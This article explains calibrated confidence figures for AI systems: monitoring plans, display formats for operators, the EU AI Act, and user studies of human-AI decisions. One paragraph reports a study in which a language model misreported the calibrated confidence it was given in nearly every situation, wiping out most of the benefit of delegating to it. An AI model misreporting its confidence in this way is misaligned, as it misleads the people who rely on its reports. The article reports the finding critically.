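Weather forecasting comes close to the conditions these methods require. A forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained. The forecast doesn't influence the rain, and the gauge records dry days as well as wet ones, so no outcomes are missing. Forecasters often round to the nearest 10%, so each figure recurs often enough to test.

Suppose a service forecasts the chance of rain each day for one town and gives a 30% chance on a tenth of the days. After a year it has about 37 such days, and the standard error of the measured rate of rain on those days is nearly 8 percentage points. With 50 towns it has 1,825 cases and a standard error of about 1 point. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because neighbouring towns tend to get rain on the same days.

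Few other uses share all of these conditions.

| Use | When the right answer arrives | Whose outcomes are missing | Many similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rain forecast | Within a day | Nobody's | Yes |
| Predicting admission from an emergency department | Usually within hours | Almost nobody's | Yes |
| Spam filter | When the user reports a mistake | Most messages' | Yes |
| Eye screening | When a specialist reads the image | Those of patients whom no specialist sees | Yes |
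| Bank loan | After months or years | Those of refused applicants | Yes |
| Recognising a new weapon in war | Perhaps never | Most targets' | No |

Predicting hospital admissions is the most similar to rain forecasting, and feedback should work well there, although seeing the prediction may influence whom staff admit. For eye screening and loans, the organisation can pay to obtain the missing outcomes for a random sample of cases. For a new weapon, neither feedback nor sampling will produce enough cases in time, so an operator has little reason to rely on a precise percentage.

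### A monitoring plan

Monitoring begins with a record of every case. At the workshop where Roth spoke, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, recommended that the Army store data on how its AI systems behave after deployment and share them between programmes, according to the National Academies. For a confidence figure, the useful entries are:

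- the input, with its source, such as the hospital, scanner or sensor
- the answer, the raw scores and the figure the operator saw
- the version of the model and its settings, including temperature and numerical precision
- any warning from the detector, and whether the system abstained
- what the operator did
- the right answer, the date it arrived, and whether it came from a random sample or because somebody acted on the case

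An organisation should respond to some changes before any new labels arrive. If someone changes the model or its settings, the organisation should withdraw the confidence figure until it has repeated the calibration. If the number of warnings, the share of abstentions, the average confidence or the size of the answer sets jumps, the figure may still be right, but the organisation has good reason to label more cases that week.

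The organisation should also label a random sample on a regular schedule, even when nothing looks unusual, because concept shift may not be visible in the inputs. The sample should concentrate on high-confidence answers, because operators already check the doubtful ones and those checks supply labels.

Pournaderi restates a bound that developers can use to choose a sample size. If they set a conformal threshold on m cases from current conditions, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the target by more than g is at most exp(−2mg²). To keep that chance below 5%, they need about 600 cases for a margin of 5 percentage points and 3,750 for a margin of 2. The bound is conservative because it holds for every target. For a target of 90% coverage, the usual approximation gives about 100 cases for a margin of 5 points and 600 for a margin of 2. Each group that matters, such as patients scanned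 on the portable machine, needs its own sample.

The organisation should decide in advance when to withdraw the confidence figure, based on the cost of errors. At the costs used earlier, 1 for a check and 10 for an error, an operator should accept an answer unchecked only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. For example, the organisation could label a random sample of 100 answers a month from those given 95% confidence, and withdraw the figure if 11 or more are wrong.

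| True accuracy of answers stated at 95% | Chance of withdrawal in a given month |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 85% | 90% |
| 80% | 99% |

A sound figure would trigger a false alarm about once in seven years, and a serious fault would rarely last two months. A fault that leaves accuracy just below 90% could last longer, but it costs less. The labels cost about 100 units a month, while the bad figure in the earlier example cost an extra 3,500 units over a thousand answers.

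An organisation that withdraws the confidence figure can keep using the system if operators check every answer. This takes more time, but each check adds a labelled case from the new conditions. Once there are several hundred cases, developers can recalibrate the figure on some of them and test it on the others. If the figure passes, the organisation can show it to operators again. If the system's accuracy has fallen so far that checking the answers takes longer than doing the work by hand, the organisation should withdraw the system too.

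## Choosing what to show the operator

After a confidence figure passes testing, an organisation still has to decide how to display it. A screen can show a percentage, a word such as "likely", a set of possible answers, a notice that the system declines to answer, or the system's record on similar past cases. Each form requires the operator to understand something different.

| Form | What the operator must understand | When it suits | Common misreading |
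|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | It is a success rate for a class of cases | The cost of an error varies from case to case | "95%" is a fact about this patient |
| Word or grade | Which range of probabilities the word covers | Quick choices between a few fixed actions | The word means whatever the reader would mean by it |
| Set of answers | The set contains the right answer at the stated rate, averaged over all cases | There are many possible answers and the operator can tell them apart | A set with one answer is almost certainly right |
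| Refusal | The system has nothing useful to offer on this case | Unfamiliar inputs, if somebody can take over | When the system does answer, the case must be ordinary |
| Record on similar cases | How the software decides which cases are similar | Accuracy differs between recognisable groups | This case must resemble the earlier ones in every way that matters |

### Percentages and counts

A percentage is the most flexible way to show confidence, because operators can compare it with their own threshold for checking an answer. The uncertainty in the percentage itself is harder to convey. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, almost all participants understood an accuracy rate, but many had difficulty with a margin of error.

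Counts show the operator how much evidence is behind a confidence figure, which a percentage alone does not. "Right on 19 of 20 such scans" and "right on 950 of 1,000 such scans" both mean 95%, but the second rests on far more evidence. With 19 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared ways of presenting uncertainty to people screening pictures for skin cancer. Showing calibrated confidence was not enough to make them rely on the AI appropriately. Presenting it as a frequency helped and also reduced the influence of their own first opinion, but they still followed the AI too readily. On their own they were right 53% of the time, far less often than the AI. With its help they improved on the cases it got right and did worse on the cases it got wrong, so overall they never outperformed the AI alone.

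### Words and hedges

A word or grade is quick to read, but it discards information. If a screen shows "high" for any confidence above 80%, an operator who should check everything below 90% can't tell which "high" answers need checking. Grades work best when their boundaries match the points at which the operator would act differently, and when the screen shows those boundaries.

Language models mostly convey confidence through their wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people interpret it. Participants saw answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the confidence scores that the researchers had computed from the models' token probabilities. Those scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC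 of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and the hedge. People's confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length. Yet participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long version (AUROC 0.54) than with the briefest (0.57). A developer who lets explanations vary in length is therefore giving operators a second, untested signal of confidence.

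The researchers simulated matching the hedge to the model's computed confidence by keeping only responses where the wording happened to match, and this narrowed the gaps in both calibration and discrimination. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People can use a hedge to identify which answers to doubt, but they then need some way of finding a better one. The models are now old, but a better model would not necessarily remove the effect of response length, because that effect comes from how people read.

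### Sets of possible answers

A conformal prediction set gives the operator a list of possible answers, and a longer list indicates a more doubtful case. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to work with no help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. People did better with conformal sets on all three tasks: recognising objects, naming the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three.

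The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so some of the gain may come from people having fewer wrong options to consider. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was right more often than the people the model assisted. For emotions, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested unfamiliar images in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label ImageNet photographs, most of them distorted with heavy blur, frost or snow. The prediction sets grew as the images became harder for the model, so they still contained the right answer fairly often. The table gives people's accuracy on distorted images that were hard for the model.

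| What people saw | Images with smaller sets (about 30 answers) | Images with larger sets (about 91 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with a percentage | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers with percentages | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Sets were the best form of AI help on these images but the worst on distorted images that were easy for the model. On those, people reached 79.5% accuracy with sets, compared with 89.6% when they saw only the top answer and its percentage. People also overlooked right answers that the sets contained, which accounted for 60% of their mistakes with sets on undistorted images.

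*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. A set such as "pneumonia or bronchitis" leaves open which is more likely and whether the doctor should consider anything else. One solution is to make people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found in a study of 2,751 people that this produced better results than letting them choose freely.

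Operators who must choose from the prediction set can be forced into mistakes they would not have made alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) analyses this harm and offers a method for keeping it below a chosen rate, with some loss of accuracy. The restriction is riskiest when conditions change. In the earlier test, mismatched settings reduced a language model's coverage from 90% to 64%, so an operator confined to the sets could have been right at most 64% of the time.

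Prediction sets can also have excellent coverage and still be useless for the decision. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) studied software that distinguishes Parkinson's disease from similar disorders and from good health. When the software returned sets instead of single answers, the right diagnosis appeared 98% of the time instead of 10% for patients with one of the similar disorders. But one version included Parkinson's disease in every set, so it never missed a case but couldn't help a doctor rule the disease out. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels that several experts gave each image, and found that the sets reliably covered the true class but often added unlikely ones.

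The conformal guarantee doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer. According to *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), several publications nevertheless use such sets to pick out accurate predictions. These sets are often more accurate, but an organisation should measure their accuracy before it lets operators accept them without checking.

### When to show nothing

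The last two columns of Zhang's table are also evidence about when a system should withhold its predictions. On hard images with the larger sets, people without AI did as well as those with sets and much better than those who saw the top answer or the top ten. The researchers suggest withholding predictions in such cases. Software can do this automatically, because the size of the set can be computed before anyone sees it. The right cut-off will differ between tasks, though. With the smaller sets, people without AI were right only about half as often as people with sets, so withholding the sets would have deprived them of useful help.

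When a system declines to answer, it should give the reason. A nurse who sees "No answer: image too blurred" knows to take another picture, and one who sees "No answer: unlike the scans used in testing" knows to find a specialist. If the message were only "unable to process", the nurse wouldn't know which to do. Operators also need to know what the system can't detect. *Explainability + Trust*, a design guide from Google's research group on people and AI (PAIR), gives the example of a running app that suggests a route after dark. The guide recommends telling the runner that the suggestions don't include street-light data, instead of giving a vague warning to "be careful".

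### The record on similar cases

Many products state only their overall accuracy. Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that doctors need information more specific to the case at hand, and cite an experiment with 272 participants. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment. Members of the public judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each case whether they were right. The AI was right in 80% of the cases.

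| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working without AI. Overall accuracy is the same number in every case, so it can't indicate which answers to doubt. To calculate the AI's accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant subgroup.

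The detailed results give little support to Gurney and colleagues' claim that the local record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, both displays made participants more likely to follow the AI. The odds that they followed it were 1.9 times as high with the local record as with the answer alone, and 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure, though the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. Both displays helped when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

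The design also limits what the experiment can show about confident errors. The researchers picked cases where the two displays were either both above 80% or both below. A local record would be most useful where it contradicts a high confidence figure, as with the portable scans in the hospital example, but no participant saw such a case.

Showing operators an AI's overall accuracy can help. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people did better when the researchers told them how accurate the AI was than when they had to judge this by watching it. Even with truthful information about an AI that was right 90% of the time, they were right only 65% of the time. People who are this much less accurate than the AI gain by following it more often. In the income experiment, people alone were nearly as accurate as the AI, so following it more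 often could help them very little.

Descriptions of where a system fails have also had mixed results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that such descriptions raised accuracy on some tasks, partly because people relied more on the AI for cases outside the described failures. The descriptions made no difference to overall accuracy on satellite images.

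### Should the screen show the calibrated figure?

If people misjudge accurate confidence figures, a designer could adjust the figures to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. People changed their answers after only about half of the advice, so they lost part of its benefit.

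The researchers trained a small network to predict how people respond to advice, then searched for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. Their formula multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by one number and adds another. If both numbers are 1, a calibrated 60% appears on the screen as 80%, and 80% appears as 92%. The recommended answer stays the same. Making the advice look more confident than it was improved the accuracy of people's final answers and increased their confidence in them.

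The obvious objection is that the method can mislead users. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this and say it is not suitable for practical use. One defence is that the formula keeps every answer in the same order, so an operator who knew it could recover the original figure. But operators who did so would presumably go back to underusing the advice.

Inflated confidence also distorts the operator's calculation of whether to check an answer. With the losses used earlier, an operator should check an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. If the screen shows 92%, the operator accepts the answer without checking, for an expected loss of 2 instead of 1. Inflation also weakens accountability, because after a mistake the operator can fairly say that the designer chose the number to influence the decision. The formula also depends on conditions staying the same. If a shift reduces accuracy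 from 80% to 60%, an unaltered figure of 80% is 20 points too high, and the inflated 92% is 32 points too high.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers a different explanation of why people can decide badly with calibrated confidence, and a remedy that doesn't require showing them a false figure. Operators often have information that the system lacks. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and each of another 100 a 60% chance, and both figures are calibrated. The doctor has also examined every patient and formed an opinion.

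| System's figure | Doctor thinks illness unlikely | Doctor thinks illness likely | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 of 80 ill (15%) | 18 of 20 ill (90%) | 30 of 100 ill |
| 60% | 4 of 20 ill (20%) | 56 of 80 ill (70%) | 60 of 100 ill |

When the doctor suspects illness despite a low figure, the examination has usually revealed something decisive. If a risky treatment is worthwhile only above 80%, the right patients to treat are the 20 whom the doctor suspects and the system rates at 30%. No sensible-looking rule selects only those patients, because a doctor who treats a suspected patient at 30% would surely treat one at 60% too. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many situations have this structure, but their proof doesn't show how common such situations are.

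Their remedy is to make the figure human-aligned, which means that the chance of illness never falls when the figure rises and the doctor's confidence stays the same or rises too. Multicalibration achieves this if the groups are defined by the operator's own confidence. In the example, the doctor records an opinion first, and the screen then shows 15%, 20%, 70% or 90%. Each of these is a true frequency, so the figure is calibrated as well as aligned, which answers the honesty objection.

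The new figure already includes the doctor's opinion, so a doctor who sees "90%" and becomes more confident because it matches that opinion is counting the same evidence twice. A colleague who sees the figure later needs to know whose opinion it includes. The hospital also needs labelled cases for every combination of opinion and figure, and has to repeat the work when staff change. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's own confidence moves towards the AI's as they work with it. That shift would make the alignment out of date even if the patients stayed the same.

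*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment in a follow-up card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI figure and could change their guess. When their first guess was poor, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards players saw, so the groups' own evidence also differed. A more practical test, which kept the worst-aligned group's game and corrected only the AI's figure, produced a gain of about 2 points.

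*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows, with data from two studies of people, that assuming alignment can speed up learning a good decision rule even when the data only roughly satisfy that assumption. Another approach is to correct the operator's confidence and leave the AI's unchanged. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers calibrated people's confidence in their own answers. When these people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident, but they did not switch to the AI's answer significantly more or less often overall.

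A system may also alter its confidence without any designer intending it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) put a language model in a game where a user decides whether to delegate tasks to it. The experiment gave the model calibrated confidence to report, but the model misreported it in nearly every situation. This eliminated most of the gains from delegation. The loss came largely from removing information that even a sophisticated user could not recover, whereas Vodrahalli's formula leaves the original figure recoverable.

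On present evidence, operators should by default see the confidence figure calibrated for the relevant group of cases. An aligned figure is worth trying where operators can record their judgement first and outcomes arrive quickly. Inflated confidence has helped in short, low-stakes experiments, but it would do the most harm where operators use the figure to decide what to check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

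The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for the specific groups of people the system will be used on. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices.

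These instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and may never reach the operator. Other articles of the Act partly address this. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act does not require a confidence figure for each answer, so a supplier could comply by stating only an overall accuracy, which did not improve decisions in the income experiment.

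As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Suppliers and deployers can find the dates that bind them in the current consolidated text.

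### A message for one case

Suppose the hospital's system reads a scan from the portable machine, where its 95% really means 70%, and states "pneumonia, 95%". The doctor could see this instead:

> The suggested finding is pneumonia, which should be checked before anyone acts on it. The system was right on 70 of 100 earlier portable scans where it was this confident. It was tested on adults in this hospital's intensive care unit from January to June 2026, and its findings were compared with laboratory results. The figure should be disregarded if the patient has a chest drain or moved during the scan. The system had only the image, not the patient's notes or test results.

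The advice is to check because 70% is below the 90% threshold set by the costs. The count shows the doctor that the evidence is modest, since with 100 scans the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. The last line shows when the doctor may know better than the system.

With this message, the doctor has to check only the conditions that a person can see and the software may miss. The software can read the patient's age, scanner type and model version itself. When one of these is outside the tested range, the software should remove the figure instead of adding another warning. The doctor would then see: "No tested figure for this scan, because the scanner's software changed on 3 November. Read the image without the system's advice."

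## Testing whether operators make better decisions

The message about the portable scan is useful only if it helps doctors make better decisions. Researchers can test this by showing a confidence figure to some people and not to others, using cases with known answers. Many have done so, but they measured different outcomes, and often one outcome improves while another stays the same.

### What a trial can measure

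Stated trust is how much operators say they trust the system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how often their final decision follows the system's answer. Appropriate reliance means following the system's right answers and overruling its wrong ones. Final accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Each time an operator overrules the system, they either correct one of the 20 wrong answers or turn one of the 80 right answers into an error.

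| Operator | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers overruled | Reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Overrules often | 10 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Overrules selectively | 2 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 88% | 88% |

An operator who overrules the AI in 20 of 100 cases, correcting ten errors but changing ten right answers to wrong ones, is no more accurate than one who always follows it. A display that raised the first operator's reliance from 80% to 100% would not change their accuracy.

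Stated trust is even weaker evidence of good decisions. In the user study for *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants trusted health predictions more and were more willing to act on them when a score based on detecting unfamiliar data was high. This is encouraging, but people can also be willing to act on wrong predictions.

*Are You Really Sure?* notes that researchers score appropriate reliance in two ways. Some check whether people follow the system more when its confidence is high, and others compare people's decisions with the right answers. A confidence display can do well on the first measure without making people's decisions more accurate.

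### Why accuracy may not rise

This happened in the IBM experiment on incomes from the opening section. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 people online to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, answering alone first and then choosing between that answer and the model's. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

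Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even in groups that had to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the confidence and people who didn't.

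On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, the cases were also hard for people, who were still less accurate than the model.

Suppose a system is right on 90% of the 800 cases where it is confident and 55% of the 200 where it is unsure, which makes 830 right answers in all. If a person takes over the 200 unsure cases, the total becomes 720 plus the number that person gets right.

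| Who answers the 200 unsure cases | Right among the 200 | Right among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 110 | 830 |
| A person who is right on 50% of them | 100 | 820 |
| A person who is right on 75% of them | 150 | 870 |

The confidence figure is the same in every row. Handing those 200 cases to a person helps only if the person gets more than 55% of them right, and their overall accuracy doesn't show whether they will. Someone who is right on 80% of all cases may be right on only half of the ones the system often gets wrong.

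Seeing the system's answer can help a person on these cases if the two make different mistakes. If the person is right on half of the 200 and the errors are independent, the person or the system (or both) will be right on about 155. Someone who always knew which answer to believe could therefore get 875 right overall. But if the person is right only where the system is also right, no way of combining their answers can get more than 830 right.

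The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because they made systematically different errors. The study didn't test the effect of displaying a confidence figure, but it suggests that doctors may have more to add than the participants in the income experiment. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gave some people a fact that the model lacked, marital status, and told them the model didn't have it. This made little difference, probably because the model was almost as accurate without it.

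The experiment also had only 36 people on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 percentage points. In the later, larger income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw the confidence figure did outperform people working without AI, perhaps because those participants had more to contribute when the AI was unsure.

### Confidence that matches the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice came from a script that was right on exactly half the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the researchers describe the confidence as calibrated, and by 2 points where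 they describe it as miscalibrated.

In this study, "calibrated" advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Confidence therefore separated right advice from wrong perfectly, which is more than calibration requires. Even a calibrated system gets some answers wrong at high confidence, and those would count as miscalibrated here. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when stated confidence matches how often the advice is right.

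The study also doesn't compare a good system with a bad one. Every participant saw the same script, in which confidence matched correctness on 8 puzzles, contradicted it on 7 and was medium on 5. The high and low labels were therefore right on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. The researchers compared different puzzles, always in the same order, and they acknowledge that learning or difficulty could have affected the result.

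The experiment is good evidence that people follow the confidence label. When the label was misleading, they more often gave up a right answer for wrong advice labeled high-confidence, and much more often rejected right advice labeled low-confidence. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, giving it 2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice. Ratings differed less between matched and mismatched advice, at 2.21 and 2.09.

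### Whether people notice miscalibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to isolating calibration. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. In the 70% group, confidence matched accuracy only on average, so even that version may not have been calibrated at every confidence level.

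After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident version and 26% of those with the overconfident version recognised the fault, less than the 33% expected from guessing. The groups reported about the same trust in the AI, but they behaved very differently on the next 30 photographs.

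| Average confidence of the AI | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Gain after a warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People averaged about 65% on these photographs without help, so a gain of about 12 points brought the group with matching confidence to roughly 77%, better than the AI. When the AI's confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people gained only about 7 points.

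The last column comes from a second experiment with another 126 people. This time the researchers told participants in advance whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated version now recognised that it was miscalibrated, but knowing this hardly improved their accuracy. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. They also came to believe its answers were less accurate, although it was still right 70% of the time.

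This bears on Perdomo and Recht's argument that people who know how a confidence figure is wrong can correct it in their heads. The warning gave people an example of overconfidence, an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, but it didn't give the exact correction for the AI they were using. Most real operators would know no more than that. Developers would do better to correct the figure in software than to warn people about it.

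### Whether calibration changes what people do

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a correction of this kind. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the rain model from 0.089 to 0.008 and that of the loan model from 0.064 to 0.006. The researchers then measured how closely each person's ratings followed the forecasts.

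Calibration alone made almost no difference to this correlation. The correlation rose when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated figures to offset the way people weigh probabilities. For example, if people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the software shows 90% when the real chance is 80%. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the versions, apart from one in which the outcomes were random.

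Correlation is a poor test of calibration, however. Suppose a model's forecasts are all 10 points too high, and people cancel more readily as the forecast rises. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast doesn't change the correlation if people's ratings all fall by the same amount. But the correction can stop people from cancelling on days when the true risk is too low to justify it. A better test would set penalties for getting wet and for cancelling, then add up the penalties people incur.

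### After a run of confident errors

In most of these experiments the AI is equally reliable throughout, but a system in use can suddenly get worse. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) simulated such a drop in a betting game. Players saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. For one group, the AI got questions 11 to 15 wrong, each with at least 70% confidence.

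The AI then returned to normal, but the players stayed wary. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the errors, and judged 78% of answers correctly instead of 89%. They earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. When the AI instead gave five right answers with very low confidence, bets fell less, but earnings fell almost as much, to 4.2 cents. When the game mixed trivia and mathematics, confident errors in one subject also lowered bets on the other, by about half as much.

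The AI's normal confidence figures in this game were not calibrated in the usual sense. Every answer with confidence above 55% was right, so the figures were far too low. They still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and players who learned the pattern could judge about 91% of answers correctly. The undisturbed group came close to that, which shows that people can learn to use miscalibrated confidence if it separates right answers from wrong ones well and they get feedback every time.

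In the game, the players' caution was a mistake because the AI had recovered, but operators can't count on a system recovering. If a calibrated system gives five answers at 90% confidence, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 100,000, so operators who see this happen are sensible to rely on the system less. When developers repair a fault, they should tell operators and show them new test results, since operators may otherwise take a long time to notice the repair.

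### Advice under distribution shift

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that experiments usually give the AI an advantage by drawing cases from the same source as its training data. They showed each participant ten cases that resembled the training data and ten that did not, such as younger defendants for a model trained on older ones. In two tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would offend again or break the terms of their release. In the third, they guessed people's professions from short biographies.

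| Task | People alone, familiar | AI, familiar | People alone, shifted | AI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, ICPSR data | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants, COMPAS data | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in every task. The gap was smaller on shifted cases, but they never did significantly better than the AI. The gap shrank partly because the AI did worse on shifted cases, so it doesn't show that people had become good at catching the AI's mistakes. In the defendant tasks, people with AI help also did worse on shifted cases than on familiar ones.

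Some participants could also change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, these participants rated the AI's help as more useful than other participants did, but they were no more accurate.

Evidence is mixed on whether people rely less on an AI under shift. In the defendant tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on shifted cases, but in the profession task they agreed with it more often. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin, in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on the AI more on out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse.

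One possible reason is that people without feedback on a model's performance judge it by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure, as Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They learn little from this about unfamiliar cases, where they may not feel sure. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) also found, in *Misplaced Trust*, that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was not confident.

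A good way of combining human and AI judgement may also stop working when the subject changes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested formulas that combine expert and model forecasts, fitting each on some topics and applying it to another. The results varied widely. On one set of questions about prices, a formula fitted on other topics did better than one fitted on the same topic. A hospital therefore can't assume that an arrangement that works in radiology will work in dermatology.

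### What the experiments show together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring effects in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

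The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while people with AI help reached 90%. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI help 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

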